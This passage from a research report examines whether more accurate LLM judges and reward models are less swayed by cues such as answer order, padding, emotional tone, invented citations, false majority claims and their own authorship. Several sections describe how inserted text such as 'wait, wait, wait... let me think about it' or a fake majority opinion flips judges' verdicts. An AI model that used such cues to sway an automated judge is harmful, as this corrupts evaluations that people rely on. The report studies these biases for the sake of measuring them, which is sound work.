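The cap applies only to the prompts on which someone measured accuracy. For a cue such as an invented majority, a in the formula is the average of the judge's accuracy with the cue and its accuracy without it. A judge could be right on every prompt without the cue and still reverse every verdict when the cue is added. Most accuracy benchmarks contain only prompts without such cues, so a high score on them does not limit how large this kind of bias can be.

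In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under other conditions. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to tell them apart by location.

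At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test on similar pictures can't distinguish between these rules, however many pictures it contains. RewardBench stores its preferred answers first, which creates the same problem for judges.

A model that relies on a shortcut can be nearly as accurate as one that uses the full input. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) studied models that predict the outcome of UK employment tribunal cases from the written judgments. Judges write these after deciding the case, so the wording can give away the result. A model that used only such giveaways, 4 percent of the features, performed almost as well as models that used the full text. But the giveaways were not essential, since models trained without them also performed adequately.

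D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that when several rules are equally accurate, which one a model learns can depend on arbitrary details of training. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave very differently on other data, and selecting for accuracy on the held-out data cannot separate them.

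One of their experiments used BERT, an early language model. They trained five copies that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, and then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent accuracy. The researchers then tested whether the models relied on gender stereotypes about jobs in sentences where other clues were enough to identify the person. The correlation between a model's gender preferences and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. More accurate models did not reliably show more or less of this bias. The rank correlation between accuracy and reliance on gender was 0.08, with a confidence interval that included zero.

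The same thing happens in reward models, which score answers during training and so act as pointwise judges. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, again varying only the seeds. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models had a mean accuracy of 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But at every size tested, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) later found substantial disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same data, even after allowing for models that score everything higher or lower. These results show that equally accurate judges can disagree, but they do not identify the cues responsible. Some of the disagreement may involve answers of nearly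 equal quality.

### When a cue predicts the right answer

In the cases so far, the most accurate judge could also be unbiased, even though accuracy alone did not guarantee it. That changes when a cue is correlated with the right answer, because a judge can then become more accurate by using the cue. The following example and its numbers are original to this report.

Each pair has one better answer. Half the pairs are easy, and a judge that looks only at the content picks the better answer 90 percent of the time. The other half are hard, and the content leads it to the better answer only 60 percent of the time. Content alone therefore gives an accuracy of

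0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75 percent

Suppose each pair now also has a label identifying which answer came from the stronger model. That answer is better in 70 percent of easy pairs and 70 percent of hard pairs. Suppose also that, once we know which answer is better, the label gives no further information about whether the content signal is right.

When the label and the content favour the same answer, the judge has no conflict to resolve. When they disagree, it should compare the odds. A content signal that is right 90 percent of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 for its choice, and an opposing label that is right 70 percent of the time gives odds of 3 to 7. Because the two signals are independent given the truth, and neither answer is more likely to be better in advance, the odds multiply:

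| Pair | Odds from content | Odds from opposing label | Combined odds for the content's choice | Best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 to 1 | 3 to 7 | 27 to 7 (79%) | Follow the content |
| Hard | 6 to 4 | 3 to 7 | 18 to 28 (39%) | Follow the label |

The most accurate policy is to follow the content on easy pairs and the label on hard ones. Its accuracy is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80 percent

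A judge that follows the labels on hard pairs, which are half of all pairs, is 5 points more accurate than one that uses content alone. But if an experimenter swaps the labels without changing the answers, the first judge's verdict changes on every hard pair, while the second judge's verdicts stay the same. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would pick the judge that the labels can sway.

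Half the verdicts flip, although an accuracy of 80 percent seems to cap the flip rate at 40 percent. The cap depends on the average accuracy over both versions of the prompt. Swapping the labels makes them right in only 30 percent of pairs, which lowers the judge's accuracy to 60 percent, so the average is 70 percent. The judge is wrong in both versions on 5 percent of pairs, all of them easy, so the flip rate is 2(1 − 0.70 − 0.05), or 50 percent.

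The advantage disappears if the label is less reliable:

| Pairs in which the label is right | Content only | Content on easy pairs, label on hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 80% |
| 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 70% |
| 30% | 75% | 60% |

A label that is right half the time gives odds of 1 to 1, so it leaves the content's odds unchanged, and following it on hard pairs lowers accuracy by 5 points. In this example, even a label that is right 55 percent of the time should not change any verdict, because the content is always at least 60 percent reliable. If the content were less than 55 percent reliable on some pairs, the label would be worth following on those. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang and colleagues explain that an optimal policy may exploit a cue that predicts correctness even weakly, but gains nothing from one that supports right and wrong answers equally often. They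 built a training method on this principle, but note that it covers only the cue that the trainers balance, so other shortcuts in the data may remain.

Better judgement of content can also make the label useless. If the judge's reliability on hard pairs rose from 60 to 75 percent, the content would outweigh an opposing label by 9 to 7. The best policy would then ignore the label and score 82.5 percent with no flips. A rise in accuracy alone therefore does not show whether the judge reads answers better or has learned to use the label.

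Better accuracy may affect some biases differently from others. If a benchmark or training set randomises the order of answers, position doesn't predict which answer is better, so a judge gains no accuracy by favouring one position. An author's name and an answer's length and tone are still linked to quality after randomising, so relying on them can still make a judge more accurate.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of problem, which they call a structural failure, from underspecification. One of their examples is a neural network that diagnosed skin lesions and relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things the image did not show, so the most accurate model on that data would have to use the marks. But the marks would be missing if the network examined patients before a doctor did.

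*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) reports a possible case among language-model judges. It tested judges on pairs of answers to maths problems, one right and one wrong. Judges were more accurate when the right answer came from the more capable model, and the gap in capability between the two models explained over 78 percent of the variation in accuracy. The paper concludes that judges favour capable models, perhaps because of their convincing style. If so, style acts as an implicit version of the label in the example. But capable models' wrong answers may also be harder to detect, which would produce the same pattern even if judges did not react to style.

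More data does not remove the incentive. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made this argument about reward models in *Beyond Reward Hacking* and built a dataset to study it. In 80 percent of its pairs, the preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right", and in the other 20 percent the rejected answer did. The odds that an answer beginning with the phrase is the preferred one are therefore 4 to 1, and a larger sample from the same source would only let a model estimate those odds more precisely.

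### What invariance guarantees and what it costs

If accuracy rewards the use of a cue, developers have to require invariance separately. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a general definition. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to a factor Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Here X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had the value z and nothing else had changed. For a label attached to an answer, this definition is much the same as the invariance equation for injected cues. It also covers factors such as tone, which affect the wording of the whole text.

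Veitch and colleagues prove that invariance can protect a model when the spurious link between the factor and the correct label strengthens, weakens or reverses in new data. Under certain assumptions about how the data arose, the invariant predictor that is most accurate on the training data is also the most accurate invariant predictor on the new data. In the last table, for example, the content-only judge scores 75 percent in every row, while the accuracy of the judge that uses labels falls from 80 to 60 percent.

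They tested this with BERT models that predicted whether readers had found an Amazon review helpful. They arranged the training data so that only 30 percent of positive reviews counted as helpful, against 70 percent of negative ones. Ordinary models learned to use sentiment to make their predictions, and did worse than chance when the researchers reversed the pattern so that 80 percent of positive reviews were helpful. Models trained with a penalty for letting their predictions vary with sentiment did better on the reversed data, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set because they no longer used the link between sentiment and helpfulness.

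D'Amour and colleagues, by contrast, found that the right constraints need not reduce accuracy. The two findings are compatible because they apply to different cases. If several rules are equally accurate and one of them ignores the cue, a model can use that rule without losing accuracy, but if the cue adds information, ignoring it lowers accuracy on data where the link holds, by 5 points in the worked example.

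The penalty does not guarantee invariance, however. Developers usually cannot observe how the same answer would have read with a different tone or length, so the penalty instead targets a statistical condition that every invariant model meets. Depending on how the data arose, the model's predictions must be independent of the factor either overall or among cases with the same correct label. Research on group fairness uses the same two conditions. A model can satisfy the relevant condition and still react to the factor in individual cases. A penalty based on the wrong condition can even strengthen that reaction, and in one experiment by Veitch and colleagues it made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

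*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trained a reward model to separate relevant from irrelevant features. The model's average reward for maths answers hardly varied with length (the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03). This is good evidence against a general preference for long or short answers, but the model could still reward length in some answers and penalise it in others, because these effects could cancel out in the average.

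Full invariance can also discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A model invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore that extra detail. They prove that the best invariant predictor is therefore not always the safest choice when circumstances change. It is the safest under further conditions, including that the link between the feature and the label is purely spurious. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that purely spurious links are the less common kind in language tasks, and that full invariance is the wrong goal for features that affect the correct label.

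Correlations in the data cannot establish whether changing a cue would change the correct label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a small artificial grammar to show that a feature can correlate with the correct label even though changing the feature would not change the label. The stronger-model label in the worked example is such a feature, since moving it to the other answer makes neither answer better. Eisenstein also shows that a feature can have no correlation with the correct label even though changing the feature would change the label.

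*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's pairwise verdicts alone cannot separate the quality of the answers from the judge's preference for a style of presentation. If a judge keeps choosing the more elaborate answer, it may favor elaboration, or the elaborate answers may be better. Telling these apart requires an assumption about the judge, independent quality labels, or an experiment that changes the presentation but not the substance.

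## Are more accurate judges less swayed by order, length and format?

More accurate judges usually change fewer verdicts when two answers swap places. The evidence on length is mixed, because newer judges have stopped favoring padded answers and started to score them lower. Few studies have tested formatting. Emotional tone affects the LLM judges of 2026 about as strongly as it affected GPT-4o.

### Eight judges on LLMBar

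The correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate comes from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, by Zongyou Yang, Yinghan Hou and Xiaokun Yang. They compared four Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Each model judged which answer was better in 419 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which many of the worse answers look attractive on the surface. They also swapped the order of the answers and, in a separate test, added a fixed string of harmless padding.

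The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32.0 percent of its verdicts after the answers were swapped, while the MiniMax judges changed 11.7 to 14.7 percent. The score for padding bias fell from 0.547 to about 0.13.

Part of the correlation between flip rate and accuracy is automatic, because each percentage-point drop in the flip rate adds half a point of accuracy. If the eight judges differed only in flip rate, the correlation would be exactly −1.

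But flips cannot explain the whole difference in accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3 percent of the pairs and Qwen3-32B on 67.8 percent, a difference of 21.5 points. The lowest flip rate in the study is 20.3 points below that of Qwen3-1.7B. If the published accuracy is close to the average over both orders, fewer flips can account for only about 10 of the 21.5 points, and the rest must come from pairs that the smaller model got wrong in both orders. The larger model was therefore better at judging content, which may also leave fewer close calls where position affects the verdict.

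No such arithmetic explains the padding result, but the choice of benchmark matters. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that on one adversarial part of LLMBar, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40 percent of pairs, while human labellers preferred it in only 13 percent. On the part with ordinary pairs, the two figures were 55 and 56 percent. A judge that favours long answers therefore loses accuracy on LLMBar by design, so accuracy there partly measures length bias.

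Which judge is more accurate also depends on the benchmark. On PandaLM, another set of answer pairs, Qwen3-1.7B scored 77.9 percent and Qwen3-32B 76.9 percent. The eight judges also provide less evidence for the correlation than their number suggests, because four are MiniMax releases with similar accuracy and flip rates. Of these four, the newest, M2.7, had the highest flip rate. Yang, Hou and Yang treat the result as an association, not as evidence of a cause.

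### Position bias in judges that rank answers perfectly

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu and colleagues varied quality and style independently. They assembled answers to factual questions from true and false statements, with the same number of statements in each answer, and added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some of the answers. Fifteen judges compared answers in pools of 30, seeing each pair in both orders, to find the five with no false statements.

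The weaker judges tended to prefer the answers with empty clauses. In the fitted model, the coefficient for this preference was 1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, but 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. These values depend on an assumption about quality, so they are useful for comparing judges but are not exact measures of any one judge's bias.

Position bias did not fade in the same way. The coefficient for the first slot was 1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.95 for GPT-5.1. A value of 1.36 means that the judge would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80 percent of the time:

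1 / (1 + e^−1.36) = 0.80

Yet all three judges found the five correct answers without a mistake, because the differences in quality were large enough to outweigh position. A judge can therefore be accurate on clear cases and still strongly prefer one slot on close ones. Other strong judges had no such preference (DeepSeek-V4-pro's coefficient was 0.01), and the samples were small, with Opus judging one pool and Sonnet and GPT-5.1 three each.

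A judge's position bias can also vary greatly between tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position coefficient of only 0.05 in this experiment, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it strongly favoured the second slot on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. Order affected Haiku's verdict in 908 comparisons. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. Order affected GPT-4o-mini, an older model, in 329 comparisons and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 142. Summaries also produced high flip rates in the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, so a judge that passes a swap test on factual answers may still fail one on summaries.

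### Reasoning before the verdict

Many newer models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with this reasoning mode on and off, using the four categories of RewardBench and showing every pair of answers in both orders. The table gives the results for the largest model, Qwen3-4B, in percent. The consistency figures come from a sample of 1,000 items.

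| Category | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Consistent after swap, off | Consistent after swap, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Chat Hard | 60.1 | 78.8 | 72.8 | 80.0 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 88.9 | 93.4 |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 | 76.4 | 96.4 |

On average, accuracy rose by 10.5 points, and consistency after swapping the order of the answers rose by 7.9. In the Reasoning category, which includes maths and code, the two rose together. In Chat Hard, where the differences between answers are subtle, accuracy rose by 18.7 points but consistency by only 7.2. Less than 4 points of that accuracy gain came from the model changing its verdict less often after a swap. Most of the rest came from pairs that the model had previously got wrong in both orders.

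Reasoning also made verdicts more stable under other cues. Average consistency across six of them, including position, rose from 85.3 to 91.1 percent, and consistency under padding rose from 73.9 to 83.5 percent. The exception was a note naming an answer's author, which changed slightly more verdicts in Chat Hard when reasoning was on.

These gains are hard to interpret for two reasons. Jayarao and colleagues did not subtract the verdicts that would have changed when the same comparison was simply repeated, so some of the improvement may be a reduction in noise. They also padded only the rejected answers, so the test mostly fails to detect judges that penalize padding. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, remained below 50 percent accuracy on Chat Hard and Safety even with reasoning, so the method needs a model that already has some ability.

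The results are less favourable in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), which compares DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without explicit reasoning. On the preference pairs in Emerton-DPO, V3 was right 39 percent of the time when the preferred answer came first and 93 percent when it came second. R1 was right 60 and 85 percent of the time, respectively. Across the study's four preference datasets, the average gap between the two positions was 34.5 points for V3 and 11 points for R1.

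By this measure, the reasoning model, R1, had much less position bias than V3. But when the researchers moved the preferred answer to a fixed position, R1 kept 82 percent of its verdicts on average, compared with 85 percent for V3. R1 may have changed more verdicts by chance, since both models ran at temperature 0.7, or position may have pushed its verdicts in different directions on different pairs.

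Text that sounds like reasoning can also sway a judge. When the researchers inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, the DeepSeek models shifted towards the later answer. They suggest that the models treat earlier text as preliminary reasoning and later text as a conclusion. V3, which is not a reasoning model, reacted similarly, so explicit reasoning cannot be the only cause.

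False claims about majority opinion did even more harm. When the researchers added such claims to prompts from Emerton-DPO, accuracy fell from 76 to 65 percent for GPT-4o, from 75 to 19 percent for Llama 3.3, and from 73 to 37 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The models' similar accuracy on clean prompts did not predict these differences, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, did far worse than GPT-4o.

On factual questions, by contrast, reasoning clearly helped. On maths questions with ten options, R1 scored 97 percent when the correct answer came first and 96 percent when it came last, while V3 scored 62 and 50 percent. R1 could work out the answer itself and then look for it in the list. A judge can't calculate which of two essays is better, and the benefit of reasoning was smaller and less consistent in those comparisons.

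*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also found a smaller position effect with more reasoning in a newer model, Claude Opus 5. The effect of option position on its yes-or-no moral judgements was −0.094 with reasoning off and +0.017 at the maximum reasoning setting, which is much smaller and in the opposite direction. A separate effect of the words themselves shrank from −0.225 to −0.057. These judgements do not compare two answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about judges.

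Reasoning does not guarantee that a judge uses the evidence it needs. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 judges that score written answers about images. Reasoning raised the average reliability score of Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.815 to 0.858, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored lower than the ordinary version (0.655 against 0.738). When the researchers removed both the question and the image, GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort lowered its scores by only a fifth of the possible amount, so it still gave credit to answers it could not check.

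### Typed decision models

The eight cheaper judges in the October 2026 test by Lukassen and colleagues are typed decision models. Such a model receives a text and a question with fixed options, such as A or B, and returns a probability for each option in a single pass, without an explanation. Most are ordinary language models that developers have fine-tuned to return probabilities. At the median, they cost one thirty-seventh as much as the LLM judges of 2026 and answer about six times as fast.

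The eight judges were also very consistent. Six of them repeated more than 99.7 percent of their verdicts on open-ended questions. But all eight had a position bias, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order of the answers. Swapping the answers changed 8 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for Jev and Perplexity Decider, the least affected judges, and 24 in 100 for Tev1, the most affected.

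Good calibration did not prevent bias. A judge is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to its verdicts match how often they are right. For example, about 80 percent of the verdicts it gives with a probability of 80 percent should be right. Tev1 and Jev had similar average calibration errors, 0.09 and 0.08, but Tev1's position bias was three times Jev's. Across the eight models, neither of two calibration measures was consistently related to average bias.

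This is possible because calibration is measured as an average over many prompts. If the better answer comes first half the time, a preference for the first slot makes the model too confident in the better answer when it comes first and not confident enough when it comes second. These errors can cancel out in the average.

Accuracy was a better guide, but only for some biases. Lukassen and colleagues do not report the correlations, but their figures for the eight models give the following values for accuracy on open-ended questions and excess changes of verdict:

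| Cue | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Order of the answers | −0.86 |
| Padding on the better answer | +0.3 |
| Emotional tone | +0.3 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | +0.8 |

More accurate models reacted less to order, as Yang, Hou and Yang found with other judges. The more accurate models did not react less to padding or tone, and they reacted more to citations. With only eight models, the weak correlations for padding and tone could easily be due to chance. The strong positive correlation for citations may even reflect better judgement, if more capable models are more likely to penalise invented sources.

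The layout of the request also had less effect on the more accurate models. The researchers moved the same text from one block into separate labelled fields. Seven of the models rarely changed a verdict by chance. Of these, the four that scored about 75 percent or higher changed 0.8 to 4.4 percent of their verdicts under the new layout, and the three that scored about 65 percent changed 4.7 to 9.4 percent. Clef Flash changed the most, although it repeated all its verdicts when the layout stayed the same.

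### Which biases have become small

Lukassen and colleagues ran the same tests on two LLM judges from 2024 and five newer ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B). The table shows how many verdicts in 100 each cue changed beyond chance. The last two columns show the range across judges.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | LLM judges of 2026 | Typed decision models |
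|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 | 0–10 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 | 2–14 |
| Emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |
| Citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 | 8–18 |
| Citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 | 8–38 |
| Irrelevant personal detail | 4 | 5 | 1–7 | 1–6 |

Position bias has become small in the newer LLM judges, at least on these pairs. Qwen3.8-27B changed 14.8 percent of its verdicts when the order was swapped, and Clef, a typed decision model built on it, changed 13.9 percent. After correction for chance, Qwen's excess is only 6 points and Clef's is 14, because Qwen also changes many verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. Someone who runs each comparison only once would see about as many inconsistent verdicts from either.

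Length bias has reversed since GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favored padded answers. Its accuracy fell from 86 to 72 percent when the worse answer was padded and rose to 95 percent when the better answer was. For the judges of 2026, padding the worse answer barely affects accuracy, but padding the better answer lowers median accuracy from 97 to 85 percent. A test that pads only worse answers, as the original CALM benchmark does, would therefore make length bias appear to have almost disappeared.

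Whether this new reaction is a bias depends on how the padding affects the answer. Both answers in these pairs reach the correct result, and the better one is better only because it is clearer and more coherent. Padding can make it less clear, so a judge that then prefers the other answer may have a good reason. Xu and colleagues found a similar distinction in GPT-4o-mini, which penalised obvious filler but always chose the more elaborately worded answer when two had the same content.

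GPT-4o-mini also chose the version with markdown formatting, such as headings or bullet points, in every pair with equal content. Lukassen and colleagues did not test for this, so the decline in position bias may not extend to formatting.

Tone remains the largest problem in these tests. When an emotional rewrite replaced the better answer, the median accuracy of the 2026 LLM judges fell from 97 to 30 percent. An angry tone had the largest effect, with the median judge keeping only 20 percent of its verdicts, compared with 56 percent for a cheerful tone. Rewriting the worse answer in the same tones had almost no effect, because the judges already preferred the other answer.

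Greater accuracy has therefore not reduced every kind of bias. The newer LLM judges were all more accurate than GPT-4o on the open-ended questions. Yet across all twelve tests, GPT-4o averaged 8.7 errors beyond chance per 100, while the median judge of 2026 averaged 9.7. Position bias fell sharply, but the newer judges reacted more strongly to padding and citations, which offset the improvement.

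Some of the remaining effect may come from the test items. When answers were rewritten in an emotional tone, differences between prompts accounted for 90 percent of the variation, on the statistical model's scale, in whether the 2026 LLM judges changed their verdicts. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. A changed verdict may be justified if the rewrite also made the answer less clear. Identifying which changes are mistakes would require human judgements of the same rewrites.

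## Do judges favour their own answers, and does this fade as they become more capable?

Many judges favour their own answers, some disfavour them, and much of what early studies measured as self-preference was ordinary error. More capable judges make fewer of these errors. But the part of the effect that seems to depend on who wrote the answer has not reliably shrunk as judges become more capable, and in one series of models it grew with size.

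Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's own answer may be the better one. If a model's answers are better than its rivals' in 70 percent of comparisons, an unbiased judge should pick them 70 percent of the time. A high rate of self-selection is therefore not evidence of bias unless we also know how good the answers were.

A swap test cannot measure self-preference, so researchers compare how different judges rank the same answer, or how one judge ranks its own answer and another model's. Neither comparison is conclusive, because a judge may rank its own answer higher than another judge does if their standards differ, and higher than another model's answer if its own is better.

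### Self-recognition

An early explanation was that models favour their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this on summaries of news articles with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model. Each model compared its own summaries with summaries by the other models and by people. In some prompts it had to choose the better summary, and in others it had to identify its own. The researchers call a model's ability to identify its own text self-recognition, which doesn't imply that the model has any concept of itself. A model could also prefer its own text without being able to identify it.

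GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Llama 2 could distinguish its own summaries only from those written by people. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both passed 90 percent accuracy. Models that became better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear.

Panickssery and colleagues warn that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference. However, the judges did not generally prefer the summaries written after training, which is evidence against one alternative explanation, that training simply improved the summaries.

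The test also had no human labels to show which summary was better, and its evidence of self-preference came from comparing judges. If two models judge the same pairs of their summaries and agree about quality, the rates at which they choose their own should add up to 100 percent. The rates added up to more, so the models disagreed in their own favour, but this cannot show which was wrong. Many verdicts also changed with the order of the summaries. GPT-4 reversed its choice on 25 percent of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 58 percent and Llama 2 on 89 percent.

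Judges may favour their own answers because the text is familiar, even if they don't recognise it as their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever had written it. A text has low perplexity when a model assigns it high probability, as a model usually does with its own output. The paper also cites research that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

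Style seems to matter too. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a third model rewrite both answers in the same style before the judge compared them. Before the rewrite, a version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training chose its own answers 18.7 percentage points more often than a panel of other models chose them. After the rewrite, the gap fell to 7.2 points.

### Tasks with checkable answers

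On maths problems, researchers can check whether a judge's preference for its own answer was deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) ran this check on 11 open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 series. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, with each pair shown in both orders, on 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and a set of programming tasks (MBPP+).

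The models that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. They were also more accurate judges, and most of their self-preference was justified. When exactly one answer in a pair was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, its choice was correct 97 percent of the time on maths and about 85 percent of the time on the other two tasks.

When Qwen2.5-72B had the wrong answer to a maths problem and its opponent had the right one, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time, compared with about 57 percent for the 3B and 7B versions. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference, and conclude that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to choose their own answer when it is wrong. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception, with a rate of only 34 percent on maths, almost the same as Llama-3.2-3B. The 86 percent figure also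 comes from few cases, because Qwen2.5-72B rarely got a problem wrong that a weaker opponent got right.

Another, simpler explanation is that the judge repeats the mistake it made when answering. Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 as 398, when the answer is 408. If it then has to choose between the two results, it may make the same error again and prefer 398, no matter who wrote it. This is an arithmetic error that looks like favouritism only because the wrong answer is the judge's own.

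### Separating self-preference from error

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They begin by breaking the measured bias into parts, using three quantities:

- Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. It describes the model as a writer, so it is not the accuracy of its verdicts.
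- LSP, or legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge chooses its own answer when that answer is better.
- ILSP, or illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that it chooses its own answer when that answer is worse.

The bias is how often the judge chooses its own answer minus how often it should:

Bias = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP)

The first term counts the comparisons in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second counts those in which it wrongly picks the other answer.

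Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 70 of 100 comparisons. It chooses that answer 90 percent of the time when it is better and 50 percent of the time when it is worse. It then awards itself 63 deserved wins and 15 undeserved ones, or 78 in total, which is 8 more than it should:

0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08

A judge can have a large bias by this formula without favouring its own answers. If it chooses by coin toss, LSP and ILSP are both 0.5 and the formula reduces to 0.5 − Acc. A weak model whose answers should win 10 percent of comparisons then has a bias of +40 points, and a strong one whose answers should win 90 percent has a bias of −40 points.

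This matters for *Beyond the Surface* by Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues, which measures bias as the same difference and treats the majority view of three other models as correct. They paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B. The bias was 41.7 points for the 0.5B model and 2.1 points for the 14B model, and they concluded that larger models are less biased. But a model that picked winners at random would show a bias of 42 points if its own answers deserved to win 8 percent of the time, which is plausible for a 0.5B model against one 140 times its size.

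The control of Roytburg and colleagues works on the cases in which the judge's own answer is worse than its opponent's. For each one, they look for another model whose answer to the same question was also worse than the opponent's. The judge then compares this substitute answer with the opponent's. There is no answer of its own to prefer, but the question is just as hard. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the excess:

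Excess = probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing another model's worse answer

In the example above, the judge chose its own worse answer 50 percent of the time. If it also chose the substitutes 42 percent of the time, ordinary error accounts for 42 of those 50 percentage points, and the excess is 8 points.

### How much of the effect is error

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, including the three described above, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Their paper reports its main result inconsistently. According to the abstract, 51 percent of the earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that most of the effect survives. But according to the introduction, judges' uncertainty accounts for 89.6 percent of the effect, and according to the conclusion,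 only 10.4 percent exceeds the control.

The results table supports the introduction and the conclusion. It lists the relative reduction from the control for 54 combinations of judge and dataset. The average reduction is 89.6 percent over the 50 combinations that do not involve news summaries. In those 50, judges chose their own worse answers 38.8 percent of the time on average, and the average excess was 4.8 points. The excess was significantly above zero in 28 of the full 54.

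The effect reversed on the news summaries, which come from the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own worse summaries 47 to 50 percent of the time but other models' worse summaries 67 to 70 percent of the time. They may not have been biased against their own summaries, because the substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been only slightly worse than the opponent's. The control ensures that both answers are worse than the opponent's, but one may be much worse than the other.

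To check for this problem, Roytburg and colleagues compared how often each judge's answers won with how often its substitutes' answers won. The two rates had a correlation of 0.85, so the control generally matched judges with models of similar ability.

### Larger models and the remaining excess

The control changes the results most for the Qwen2.5 series. The table shows results on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, with Llama-3.1-70B as the opponent throughout. The third column can be calculated from the other two.

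| Judge | Chose its own worse answer | Chose another model's worse answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

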